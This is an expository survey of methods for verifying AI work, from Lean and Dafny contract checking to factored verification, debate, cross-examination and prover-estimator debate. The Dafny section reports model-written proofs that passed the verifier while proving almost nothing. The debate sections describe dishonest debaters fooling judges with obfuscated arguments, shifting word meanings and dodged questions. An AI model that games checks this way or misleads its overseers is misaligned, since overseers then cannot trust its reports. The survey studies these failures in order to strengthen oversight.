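The audit can still miss a word with two meanings. In one textbook exercise about a ring of matrices, "ideals" means two-sided ideals. The corresponding word in Lean means left ideals, for which the result is false. The audit's record included evidence of Lean's definition, but nothing required the model to compare it with the textbook's.

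Missing context causes the opposite problem. Another exercise is to prove a result about operators on a space, and the Lean version adds the assumption that the space has finitely many dimensions. Experts accepted the translation because the textbook assumes this throughout, but the audit rejected it because the exercise itself doesn't state the assumption. A test on single statements can't show whether an audit with access to the whole book would do better. Zhao and colleagues used FYAN to build a library of 20 connected units on differential equations, with 9,355 lines of Lean, but they did so before adding the audit.

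Software has a similar gap between what someone wants and what a proof establishes. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reproduced a system that writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. With Claude Opus 4.7, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples, but only 1.9% had a proof tied to a formal definition of what the program should do. When the expected results were written as assumptions, Dafny checked them only when the program ran, so the proof showed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. The other accepted programs may still have been correct, but their proofs were not evidence of it.

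Ordinary tests can help catch faulty specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote specifications and proofs for 110 Dafny programs, using the verifier's error messages as feedback. They succeeded on 98.2% of the programs, and test cases with known answers exposed every specification that was wrong or incomplete.

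### Contracts between the parts of a program

Verifying a large program all at once is often impractical, so verifiers such as Dafny give each function a contract. The precondition states what must be true when another function calls it, and the postcondition states what will be true when it returns. As *FM-Agent* (2026) explains, the caller must establish the precondition and may then assume the postcondition.

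*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a function that reads four bytes from memory without checking that four bytes are there. Whether this is an error depends on the callers. An AI agent first proposed the precondition that the memory address must not be null, but a checker found a case where the address was valid and fewer than four bytes followed it. The function passes when the precondition requires four readable bytes, and the checker can then determine whether each caller provides them.

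Unlike factored verification, this method covers the connections between parts in its separate checks. But somebody has to write contracts that fit together. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could. They built 300 programs, each a chain of two to five functions where each function's output is the next one's input. They removed the contracts and asked 13 models to write new ones that would let the whole program pass Dafny's verifier.

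Almost all the models could write valid Dafny, but their contracts rarely passed verification. With eight attempts per program, GPT-4o produced valid syntax for 99.7% of programs and a verified result for 0.3%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 7%. The paper gives an average of 3.69%, but the results in its table average about 1.3%. In the 2026 conference version, Xu and colleagues added 100 programs with more complicated connections, and the best model verified only 2% of the chains. Models had verified more than 58% of programs on earlier single-function tests.

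In a typical failure, one function adds up the digits of a number and passes the sum to another function that requires a non-negative input. The sum is never negative, but the first function's contract doesn't include that guarantee, and the verifier uses only the contract, not the code inside the function. The program therefore fails verification even though both functions are correct. In an analysis of 900 failures, 39% involved similar mismatches between contracts. In another 22%, the contracts or proofs contradicted the code.

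These failures are safer than the ones that factored verification allows, because the verifier rejects a correct program instead of accepting a faulty one. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the original verified programs, working piece by piece with up to ten rounds of feedback, and succeeded in 47% of attempts. In the test, which gave no feedback, it verified 3.3% of them. The failures therefore don't show that models are incapable of the task, which Xu and colleagues imply by blaming the models' architecture.

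Nobody seems to have published results on this benchmark for newer models, but they do much better on related tasks. According to *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 verification tasks from projects in the programming language Rust. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, dealt directly with contracts that don't fit. They describe three ways this can happen:

- The called function guarantees too little. For example, it reverses a list, but its contract doesn't mention this, so the caller can't rely on it.
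- The called function demands too much, such as a condition that it doesn't need and that the caller can't meet.
- The caller demands too little from its own callers, and so can't provide what the called function needs.

Earlier systems finished the called functions first and then made their contracts final, so they could not repair a contract when a problem turned up in work on a caller. VERDICT assigns an AI agent to each function. An agent can start by guessing the contracts of the functions that its own function calls, and later ask the agents for those functions to change them. When a contract changes, the agents for its callers recheck their proofs, so a repair can spread through many functions.

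Lin and colleagues tested this on a C program of about 20,000 lines that reads X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. Its 210 functions form chains of calls up to 16 levels deep. All three systems used Claude Opus 4.5:

| System | Proved free of runtime errors | Model's own conditions proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 100% | 90.6% | 5.7 hours |
| PREGUSS | 58.3% | 59.6% | 70 hours |
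| SpecSyn | 23.5% | 45.8% | 18 hours |

The first column gives the share of potential errors, such as reading invalid memory, that the verifier ruled out. The second covers contracts and other conditions that the model wrote to support those proofs. About 9% of VERDICT's remained unproved, so the guarantee is incomplete. It also doesn't establish that the program reads certificates correctly.

The requests for changes mattered only in programs with long chains of calls. On two smaller parts of the certificate program, removing them reduced the share of proved conditions from 99.7% to 81% with Opus and 84% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On four programs with shorter chains, removing them made almost no difference.

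Every chain of contracts ends with assumptions about whoever uses the program. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) proves that 259 functions in C libraries use memory safely, but only under stated assumptions, because a library's developers don't know which programs will call it.

Contracts could also connect the parts of a written report. If one agent writes about the people who completed the trial and another about those who dropped out, both contracts could require figures for 30 June that add up to all 120 participants. Completion figures from March would fail that condition, as would totals of 85 and 30, which add up to only 115.

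The closest test of contracts in ordinary language is still about software. For *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), language models summarised in English what each function needs and does, and used the summaries to look for memory errors. On 1,711 test cases, 897 of them with errors, the results depended on the model:

| Model | False alarms without contracts | False alarms with contracts | Errors missed without contracts | Errors missed with contracts |
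|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 307 | 183 | 4 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63 | 137 | 44 | 31 |

Only Sonnet improved without getting worse in another respect. If a summary leaves out a condition, every later check that relies on the summary can repeat the mistake, and there is no formal verifier to reject it.

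## Experiments in judging an argument one step at a time

Checking a program one function at a time works because each function's contract states what the next check needs. Arguments in ordinary language rarely come with contracts, so a person who checks one step can rely only on what that step contains. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that many people or models can do complex intellectual work together even if each sees only a little of the problem. Factored verification applies this idea to checking.

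### Ought's film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested the idea on people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a tree-shaped argument for the claim, with several subclaims and quotes from the review supporting each one. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine each step.

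Some judges saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. None of the judges saw the review or the rest of the tree. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 trees of about four steps each, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The judges could not have relied on background knowledge, because people who saw only the main claims guessed right for just 20 of 51.

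To turn several estimates into one verdict, Ought had to decide which estimate to use for each step and how high it had to be. The best settings used almost the lowest estimate and passed a step if that was above 23%:

| | Argument passed | Argument failed |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | 10 | 14 |
| False claim | 1 | 24 |

Of the 11 arguments that passed, 10 were for true claims, a precision of 0.91. But only 10 of the 24 true claims passed, a recall of 0.42.

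Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, to pass as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.8. Most other settings did worse:

| Estimate used for each step | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Accepting every argument would have given a precision of 0.49, so 0.60 is not much of an improvement. The results depended so heavily on the settings because people disagreed widely about the same step. People also tended to believe what they read, and their average rating was usually above 50% even for false claims.

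The experiment did not show that splitting an argument further helps. Simpler trees, with quotes but no subclaims, reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36 with settings fitted to them, and Ought could not tell whether the difference from trees with subclaims was real. The experts were also Ought employees who picked claims that suited small trees, and some participants judged several steps of the same tree.

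### Why false claims passed

To understand the mistakes, Ought looked at the setting that used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It lists nine false claims that passed, although the precision and accuracy it reports for this setting imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic take on history, and none of the subclaims states that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular.

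This is an error of combination, because the main claim does not follow even if every subclaim is true. The judges of that step had the information they needed to notice the gap, but they missed it. Rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, so the opposing expert had no way to point out that evidence was missing.

In another case, the judges lacked the information they needed. They were judging the claim that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotes were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear, for example by mentioning that one of the activists was a college graduate, but these clues were hard to condense into a 200-character rebuttal. More generally, Ought says that a claim could seem more than 60% likely from a quote but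 less than 10% likely to someone who had read the full review.

Short quotes also made it hard to support some true claims. One reviewer showed approval of a film through a long paragraph about the small humiliations its heroine suffers. The paragraph was positive as a whole, but no single sentence in it conveyed much about the film's quality.

Ought suggested building larger trees and letting opponents make claims of their own, which would bring the method closer to debate.

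### Summarising a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) divided up a different kind of work, summarising novels. They trained versions of GPT-3, which could read only about 1,500 words at a time, to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. For each passage, the model also saw summaries of what came before.

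This made the model much easier to supervise. People could judge each summary without reading the book, because they compared it only with the text the model had been given. Each training example for a whole book would have cost over 50 times as much to collect.

To test the final summaries, Wu and colleagues had people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of them from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries, but on average it did much worse than human writers. Its summaries of whole books also got lower ratings than its work on any of the separate tasks, because errors accumulated at each level.

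The final summaries often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, by a version trained only to imitate human examples, moves from his expectation that politics will be brutal to a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, and then to US policy in the Middle East. Each sentence may reflect something in the book, but the summary doesn't connect them.

Missing context also caused factual errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

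Wu and colleagues suspected that some problems of this kind might be impossible to fix. Suppose dozens of small details in a novel suggest a growing resentment. Each may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so the final summary omits a major theme even though every chapter summary is reasonable. Current models can read a whole novel at once, but the same loss can occur whenever one agent works from other agents' summaries.

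### When the judge lacks the deciding fact

The observation-aliasing theorem in *Global Coherence* gives an exact condition for when missing information makes mistakes unavoidable. Someone with a limited view may be unable to tell several possible situations apart. They can guarantee a correct action if and only if, for every view they might have, at least one action is correct in all the situations that produce that view.

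If, for every view, some action is right in all the situations that look that way, they can choose that action. If some view has no such action, whatever they do will be wrong in at least one of the situations that look that way.

Two reviews could both contain the quotes about rich kids and slumming brats, even if one film is about teenagers and the other is about graduates. A judge who sees only the quotes has to give the same verdict on both, but the claim about high-school activists is true of only one film. The judge could safely answer "I can't tell", but then someone else would have to read the review.

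If *k* situations look the same and each needs a different answer, random guessing cannot guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*. Discussion doesn't help unless a participant has seen something that distinguishes the situations.

*Global Coherence* tested this with records of 60 events in which three teams made, undid and reapplied changes to a shared setting. GPT-6 Sol had to name the current version. In half the tasks, the researchers hid the last event, which could have been any of three operations, each leading to a different answer. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 40:

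| Arrangement | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 40 | 12 |
| Medium reasoning effort | 40 | 17 |
| High reasoning effort | 40 | 14 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 | 13 |
| Majority of five answers | 40 | 13 (of 39) |
| A tool that cannot reveal the event | 40 | 13 |
| A tool that can reveal the event | 40 | 40 |
| The prompt states the current version | 40 | 40 |

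The results ranged from 12 to 17 correct, and none was significantly better than the roughly 13 expected from guessing. The theorem already implied that more reasoning or voting could not reliably help, but the experiment adds some evidence about how models behave when they lack a fact. GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence fell from 100% to between 35% and 45%, which suggests that it detected the problem.

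Other models did worse than guessing. On 80 new tasks with the last event hidden, Claude Opus 5.5 got 13–21 right and Claude Haiku 5.5 got 0–6, depending on the arrangement, compared with about 27 expected from guessing. Haiku usually named the version from before the hidden event, as if that event had changed nothing. GPT-3 may have done something similar when it interpreted a request for someone's hand as a marriage proposal. A judge without the deciding fact may make the same wrong assumption every time, in which case repeated votes would make the verdict look more certain without correcting it.

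### Steps that carry the information they need

Dividing a task works much better if each step includes everything relevant to it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system treated each move as a separate task and gave the model only the information needed for that move. It sampled answers until one had *k* more votes than any other.

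If each answer is correct with probability *p* and all the wrong answers are the same, the correct move wins with probability

*p*ᵏ ÷ (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the chance of any mistake in the whole solution is about 1%. This assumes errors are independent, so the system also discarded answers with signs of possible shared errors, such as bad formatting. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

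However, Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance how to divide the puzzle, and they could pass on everything that mattered by recording the disks' positions. A film review has no such compact record, so nobody can be sure which sentence a later judge will need.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite mathematical proofs as modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, conclusion and reasoning. A judge checks one module at a time but also sees the premises and conclusions of any modules that module relies on. In one proof, a lemma established that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The judge caught the mistake. The set containing 1 and −2, for example, meets the first condition but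 not the second.

Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with a judge that read the whole proof, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. On competition problems, both methods found around 90% of the errors when repeated runs were combined, but checking modules raised fewer false alarms. On research papers, which are longer and harder, checking modules found considerably more errors. Its weakness is that the rewritten proof may differ from the original, so they added an optional step in which a model compares the two and corrects any differences.

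### Combining step-level and whole-answer judges

If judges of steps and judges of whole answers miss different errors, using both should catch more. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the work of AI research agents and tested whether judges scored the original higher than the altered version. GPT-5.4 detected 38% of the errors when it scored final reports as a whole and 55% when it scored them in parts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 33% and 57%. But each planted error was confined to one step or passage, which favours judging in parts. Judging the whole text worked better for some problems that depend on context, such as a report that strays from the question.

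Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, examined which mistakes the two approaches share. Their system, Theoria, rewrites an answer as a list of established facts that changes one step at a time. Every change needs a justification, which can be a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. For example, before a step can divide by *x*, the list must include the fact that *x* is not zero. Judges check whether each justification covers the entire change. Unlike Ought's judges, they also see the problem and the full proof.

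On 185 expert-level questions, Theoria accepted 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex instead rated their confidence in whole answers, and Saldivar and Slivinski counted the 105 answers each rated highest as accepted. Of those, 97 matched the key for Opus and 98 for Codex, so checking steps was no more accurate overall.

The methods made largely different mistakes, however. On 15 problems, at least one method accepted a wrong answer, but on 13 of these at least one other method rejected it. Requiring agreement therefore improved accuracy, though the stricter rules accepted fewer answers:

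| Rule for accepting an answer | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Theoria accepts | 105 | 91.4% |
| Opus accepts | 105 | 92.4% |
| Codex accepts | 105 | 93.3% |
| At least two accept | 109 | 93.6% |
| Theoria and Opus accept | 77 | 96.1% |
| All three accept | 67 | 97.0% |

The figure of 13 out of 15 overstates how well the combination works, because all three methods also rejected many correct answers. The original answer was right on 58 of the 80 questions where Theoria rejected the answer. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from combining step-by-step judging with whole-answer judging. Theoria and Opus had two mistakes in common out of 14, and Theoria and Codex had four out of 11, but so did Opus and Codex, which both judged whole answers. Adding a different model might therefore help as much as adding a different method. The numbers are small, and they are slightly inconsistent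 because this analysis counts eight mistakes for Theoria instead of nine.

A further test used GPT-5.5 for both methods, on 95 proofs with one planted error each. Judging each step separately caught 90 of the errors, and judging the whole proof at once caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where the step judges caught 29 of 32 and the whole-proof judge caught 20. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems. This is better evidence that the method matters. It also suggests that whole-proof judging adds little for errors of this kind, because it caught only one that the step judges missed.

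The argument for also judging the whole answer depends more on errors that no single step contains. Saldivar and Slivinski point out that Theoria can miss a gradual shift in a word's meaning over several steps if each step seems acceptable. Tests with one planted error per proof may include few such cases. So the evidence supports judging both the steps and the whole answer, but it doesn't establish how much a whole-answer judge would help with the errors where it is most needed.

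Combining the two approaches within one search may also work better than counting their votes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, which looks for errors in a whole solution, then in each of two parts, and then in smaller parts of those. The model has the full text even when it is checking one part. It then examines each suspected error separately to decide whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

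Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with 16 votes on the whole solution, using the open model gpt-oss-120b and allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. On research-level mathematics, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid solutions, compared with 36% for voting. It also did better when both methods were given the same amount of computation. These results may be slightly optimistic because the researchers set the rejection thresholds on the test data. In a separate trial with stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after corrections.

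## Debate and cross-examination

In Ought's experiment, the opposing experts could only quote from the film review, so they could not tell a judge that evidence was missing. In debate, by contrast, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who may know much less than they do. One model gives an answer and supports it with a few claims. Its opponent disputes one of these, and the first model defends it with smaller claims. The dispute keeps narrowing until it reaches a sub-claim the judge can check, and the judge's decision on that sub-claim settles the debate.

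*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A second model reviews the change and claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes a step that uses a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version. A person can settle this by looking up which version is installed, without reading the rest of the program.

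Developers would use debate mainly in training. If every false answer depends on a flaw that an opponent can find, models that learn to win debates should also learn to answer truthfully.

But narrowing has the same weakness as factored verification. Suppose a debater presents the trial report. The opponent knows that the figures don't add up, but has to pick one claim to dispute. Whichever claim the opponent picks, the judge finds it in the source, and the debater wins.

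### Problems and fixes from debates between people

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate in 2019 with people in place of models. An honest debater argued for the right answer to a physics puzzle, and a dishonest one argued for a wrong answer. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, partly because the dishonest debater could dodge questions.

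The researchers therefore introduced fixed rounds. Each debater makes two to four short claims and objects to the other debater's claims, and the next round is about one of the disputed objections. The fixed rounds made it harder to change the subject but exposed several problems with how claims combine.

Some dishonest arguments contained no false claims. The debater would break the puzzle down in the wrong way and fill in the steps with true statements, leaving the honest debater no claim to dispute. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) addresses this by adding a question to every round: given the claims made here, which answer is better? The debate can turn to that question as it can to any claim. In the debate about the trial, the opponent would use it to point out the missing five people, and could also use it to raise an omission, such as side effects that made people quit.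 The judge still has to follow the argument about how the claims combine, which is easy with four figures but may become difficult with forty.

Words can also change meaning between rounds. There are four primes up to 10, namely 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, and defends this by counting each half:

- There are three primes between 0 and 5.
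- There are two primes between 5 and 10.

If the opponent disputes the count in the lower half, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the upper half, the debater lists 5 and 7. The argument counts 5 twice, but if the opponent objects to that, the debater can reply that the upper half starts just above 5, so the halves don't overlap. No single meaning supports the whole argument:

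| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | Are there two primes in the upper half? | Can we add the two counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, 5 is in both halves |
| No | No, only 7 | Yes |

Cross-examination fixes this by saving a copy of a debater whenever that debater makes a claim. The opponent can later question the copy and show the judge its answer. In Barnes and colleagues' example, the opponent asks what "between 5 and 10" means, and the copy answers that the range excludes 5. The opponent then disputes the count in the upper half and wins, because the only prime there is 7. If the copy had said that the range includes 5, the opponent would have disputed the addition instead.

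The same thing happened in the physics debates. In an argument about a melting iceberg with air trapped inside, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one step and only the ice in another.

Another problem arises when a debater knows that some claims conflict but not which is false. Suppose both sides agree that 120 people enrolled and that everyone either completed the trial or dropped out. The dishonest debater claims that 85 completed it and 30 dropped out, which adds up to only 115. The honest debater might give each figure a 50% chance of being right, but the judge couldn't tell from these two probabilities that the figures conflict. A judge who treated them as independent would calculate a 25% chance that both were right.

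Barnes and Christiano's remedy is conditioning. When a debater puts a series of questions, both sides must answer each one on the assumption that the questioner's own earlier answers are correct. The honest debater then gives a 50% chance that 85 people completed the trial, and a 0% chance that 30 dropped out if 85 completed it. The chance that both figures are right is

0.5 × 0 = 0.

This multiplication is valid even if the claims aren't independent, unlike the multiplication in Elicit's Factored Verification system. Barnes and Christiano also score debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities rather than on who wins. Otherwise, a debater who gave a 99.99% chance to something that was really 98% likely would beat an honest opponent 98% of the time.

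### Why the copy must not know what happened next

Cross-examination works because the copy dates from when the debater made the claim, before the debater knew whether the opponent would dispute the count in the upper half or the addition. A copy that knew could include 5 when the dispute was about the count and exclude it when the dispute was about the addition. Without knowing, it has to give one answer for both cases, and no answer works in both.

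The copy could still answer at random. Barnes and colleagues therefore let the opponent ask the same question about ten times, each time to a fresh copy, which makes contradictory answers likely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination as erasing a debater's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true.

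Police officers use the same idea when they question two suspects in separate rooms. It also appears in the theory of interactive proofs in computer science, where powerful but untrustworthy provers try to convince a checker with little computing power. With one prover, the checker can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With two provers who cannot communicate, the checker can settle any problem in NEXP, which is probably a larger class and includes problems whose proofs are far too long for anyone to read. Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP in the same way, and the saved copy serves as the separated prover.

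To see where the extra power comes from, suppose a debater misreports the result of a calculation with a million steps, each changing a few digits in an enormous table. At least one step must be wrong, and an opponent who always knew which half contained the error could find it by halving the calculation 20 times. But the table is too large to show the judge, so the debater can only loosely describe its state at the halfway point. That description may fit the first half of the calculation under one reading and the second half under another, as the word "between" did in the argument about primes.

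With cross-examination, the opponent can ask copies of the debater from the start of the debate for particular digits at particular steps. The copies don't know what has been said since then, so if they answer consistently, it is as if the debater had written out the whole calculation in advance. A complete calculation with a false result has a specific wrong step, which the judge can check using only a few digits. If the debater now gives different digits for that step, the opponent can show the judge that they contradict the copies' answers.

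### When honest debaters contradict themselves

A contradiction is good evidence of dishonesty only if honest copies would have agreed. Readers of the 2019 work pointed out that an opponent could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest copies might well answer differently. Copies may also agree but use different words, such as "dog" and "canine". Yes-or-no questions avoid that problem, but a dishonest debater could then always answer yes. One reader suggested reversing some questions at random, so that one copy is asked "Is it a dog?" and another is asked "Is it not a dog?"

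The ten attempts also make it easier to trap an honest debater, because the rules let the opponent choose which answer to show. If honest copies misunderstand a question one time in twenty, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Showing the judge all ten answers would reveal that nine of them agreed.

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the researchers designed substitutes that treated inconsistency more leniently. In one, when a debater gives an unexpected answer, the debate returns to the point where the disputed term first appeared. The debater commits to a meaning, and the opponent can choose again what to dispute. An honest misunderstanding then only delays the debate, but the rule depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back.

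Another substitute uses teams of two. A teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original claim answers the question, which encourages debaters to leave clear notes about what they mean. In an early version, the challenger's team won the debate if the challenger's teammate correctly told the two answers apart. Readers noticed that a blind guess would succeed half the time, so any team with a less than even chance of winning should issue a challenge, even a groundless one.

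Barnes and colleagues also worry that cross-examination could make training unstable. Both debaters are copies of the same model, and the rules reward a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies. There may be no stable strategy that achieves both.

Follow-up questions can also test a model outside debate. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that reads a model's answer and explanation, writes yes-or-no questions, and works out which replies would be consistent with the explanation. For example, if a model advises against a drug because the patient is allergic to penicillin, the system might ask whether another patient with the same allergy could take it. If the model's reply differs from the expected one, its answers don't fit its explanation, but the test doesn't show which of them is wrong.

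### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

All these fixes work only if the honest debater can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. A number that is not prime must have a factor from 2 to its square root, so the debater splits that range into two parts and claims that neither contains a factor.

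The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but it can't always tell which. If it could, about a thousand such choices would lead it to the factor, solving the hard problem. So it has to guess, and after one wrong guess it is disputing a true claim. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the claims are unambiguous and the dishonest debater doesn't know where the factor is either.

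The honest debater can present a proof that the quick test is reliable, but the dishonest debater can reply that this proof must also contain an error somewhere. Neither can point to an error in the other's argument. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because the honest argument has no false steps and the dishonest one has very few. If one step in a million is false, a judge who checks a thousand has a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

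Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They were more worried about the physics puzzles. As far as they could tell, every puzzle they had been studying allowed an obfuscated argument with no obvious feature to distinguish it from an honest one. Honest arguments were also long. Two of them already contained about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

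They also give a general recipe for defending a false conclusion F. The debater chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, "if A, then F" is false because F is false. If A is false, "if A, then F" counts as true in logic, so only "A" is false. The debater can then split both claims again in a similar way. After ten rounds, the argument is a version of the lottery paradox. It has 1,024 claims, each of which seems about 99.9% likely to be true, and exactly one of them is false.

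The PSPACE and NEXP results avoid this problem only because they assume that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, the guarantee shrinks to MA, which is roughly the class of problems for which a debater can write out the whole proof and a program can check it quickly. Narrowing the dispute was meant to avoid checking the whole argument, so this limit removes much of its benefit.

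### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, does not require the honest side to find the flaw. The two models have different jobs:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks it into sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. It also gives probabilities for combinations of them.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim, breaks it down further, and states whether its probability was too high or too low.
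4. This repeats until the judge can check a sub-claim directly.

In each round, the system compares the estimator's probability for the chosen sub-claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the smaller claims. In the final round, the system compares it with the judge's verdict instead. The prover gains points in proportion to the error if it correctly predicted the direction of the error, and loses them if it was wrong.

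Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of ten ranges. The estimator knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. The prover's conclusion needs all ten, so it gets a probability of zero. To gain points, the prover must now find an error in the estimates. If it picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average it gets

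0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

A prover who cannot locate the flaw therefore gains nothing from hiding it.

However, a dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a true argument. If the conclusion depends on 60 steps, the estimator can insist that exactly one is wrong and give each step a 1 in 60 chance of being that one. Each estimate is off by less than 2 percentage points, but the conclusion's estimated probability falls from 100% to zero.

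To rule this out, the honest prover's argument must be stable, meaning that if every sub-claim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small ρ. In the 60-step argument, ρ is 60. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If 40 of 60 studies did, removing the majority would mean overturning 10 of those 40, so each favourable study would need a 25% chance of being wrong. That makes ρ equal to 4, and it would still be 4 with 600 studies in the same proportions.

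Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate with *d* rounds. An honest prover with a stable argument, who knows the answer to every sub-claim, can expect a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator. And for any prover who answers correctly a fraction *c* of the time, some estimator can hold its average score to about

*c*/ρᵈ⁺¹,

with a small margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. The limit on dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument should not help them.

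But the method also rejects some correct arguments, namely those that fail if any one of many steps is wrong. Mathematical proofs are often like this. The protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both unless the prover can find a more robust argument for the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proving mathematical sub-claims in Lean and using debate for the rest. The four trial figures would be a borderline case. The claim that they are all correct depends on every one of them, but with only four claims, ρ is at most 4.

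The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, not for each debate. The difference in score between honest and dishonest provers shrinks quickly with more rounds. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, a prover who is always right has an expected score of at least 1/256, compared with at most about 0.7/256 for one who is right 70% of the time. The estimator's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, so training would have to find one another way.

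The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the definition above comes from the corrected version of July 2026.

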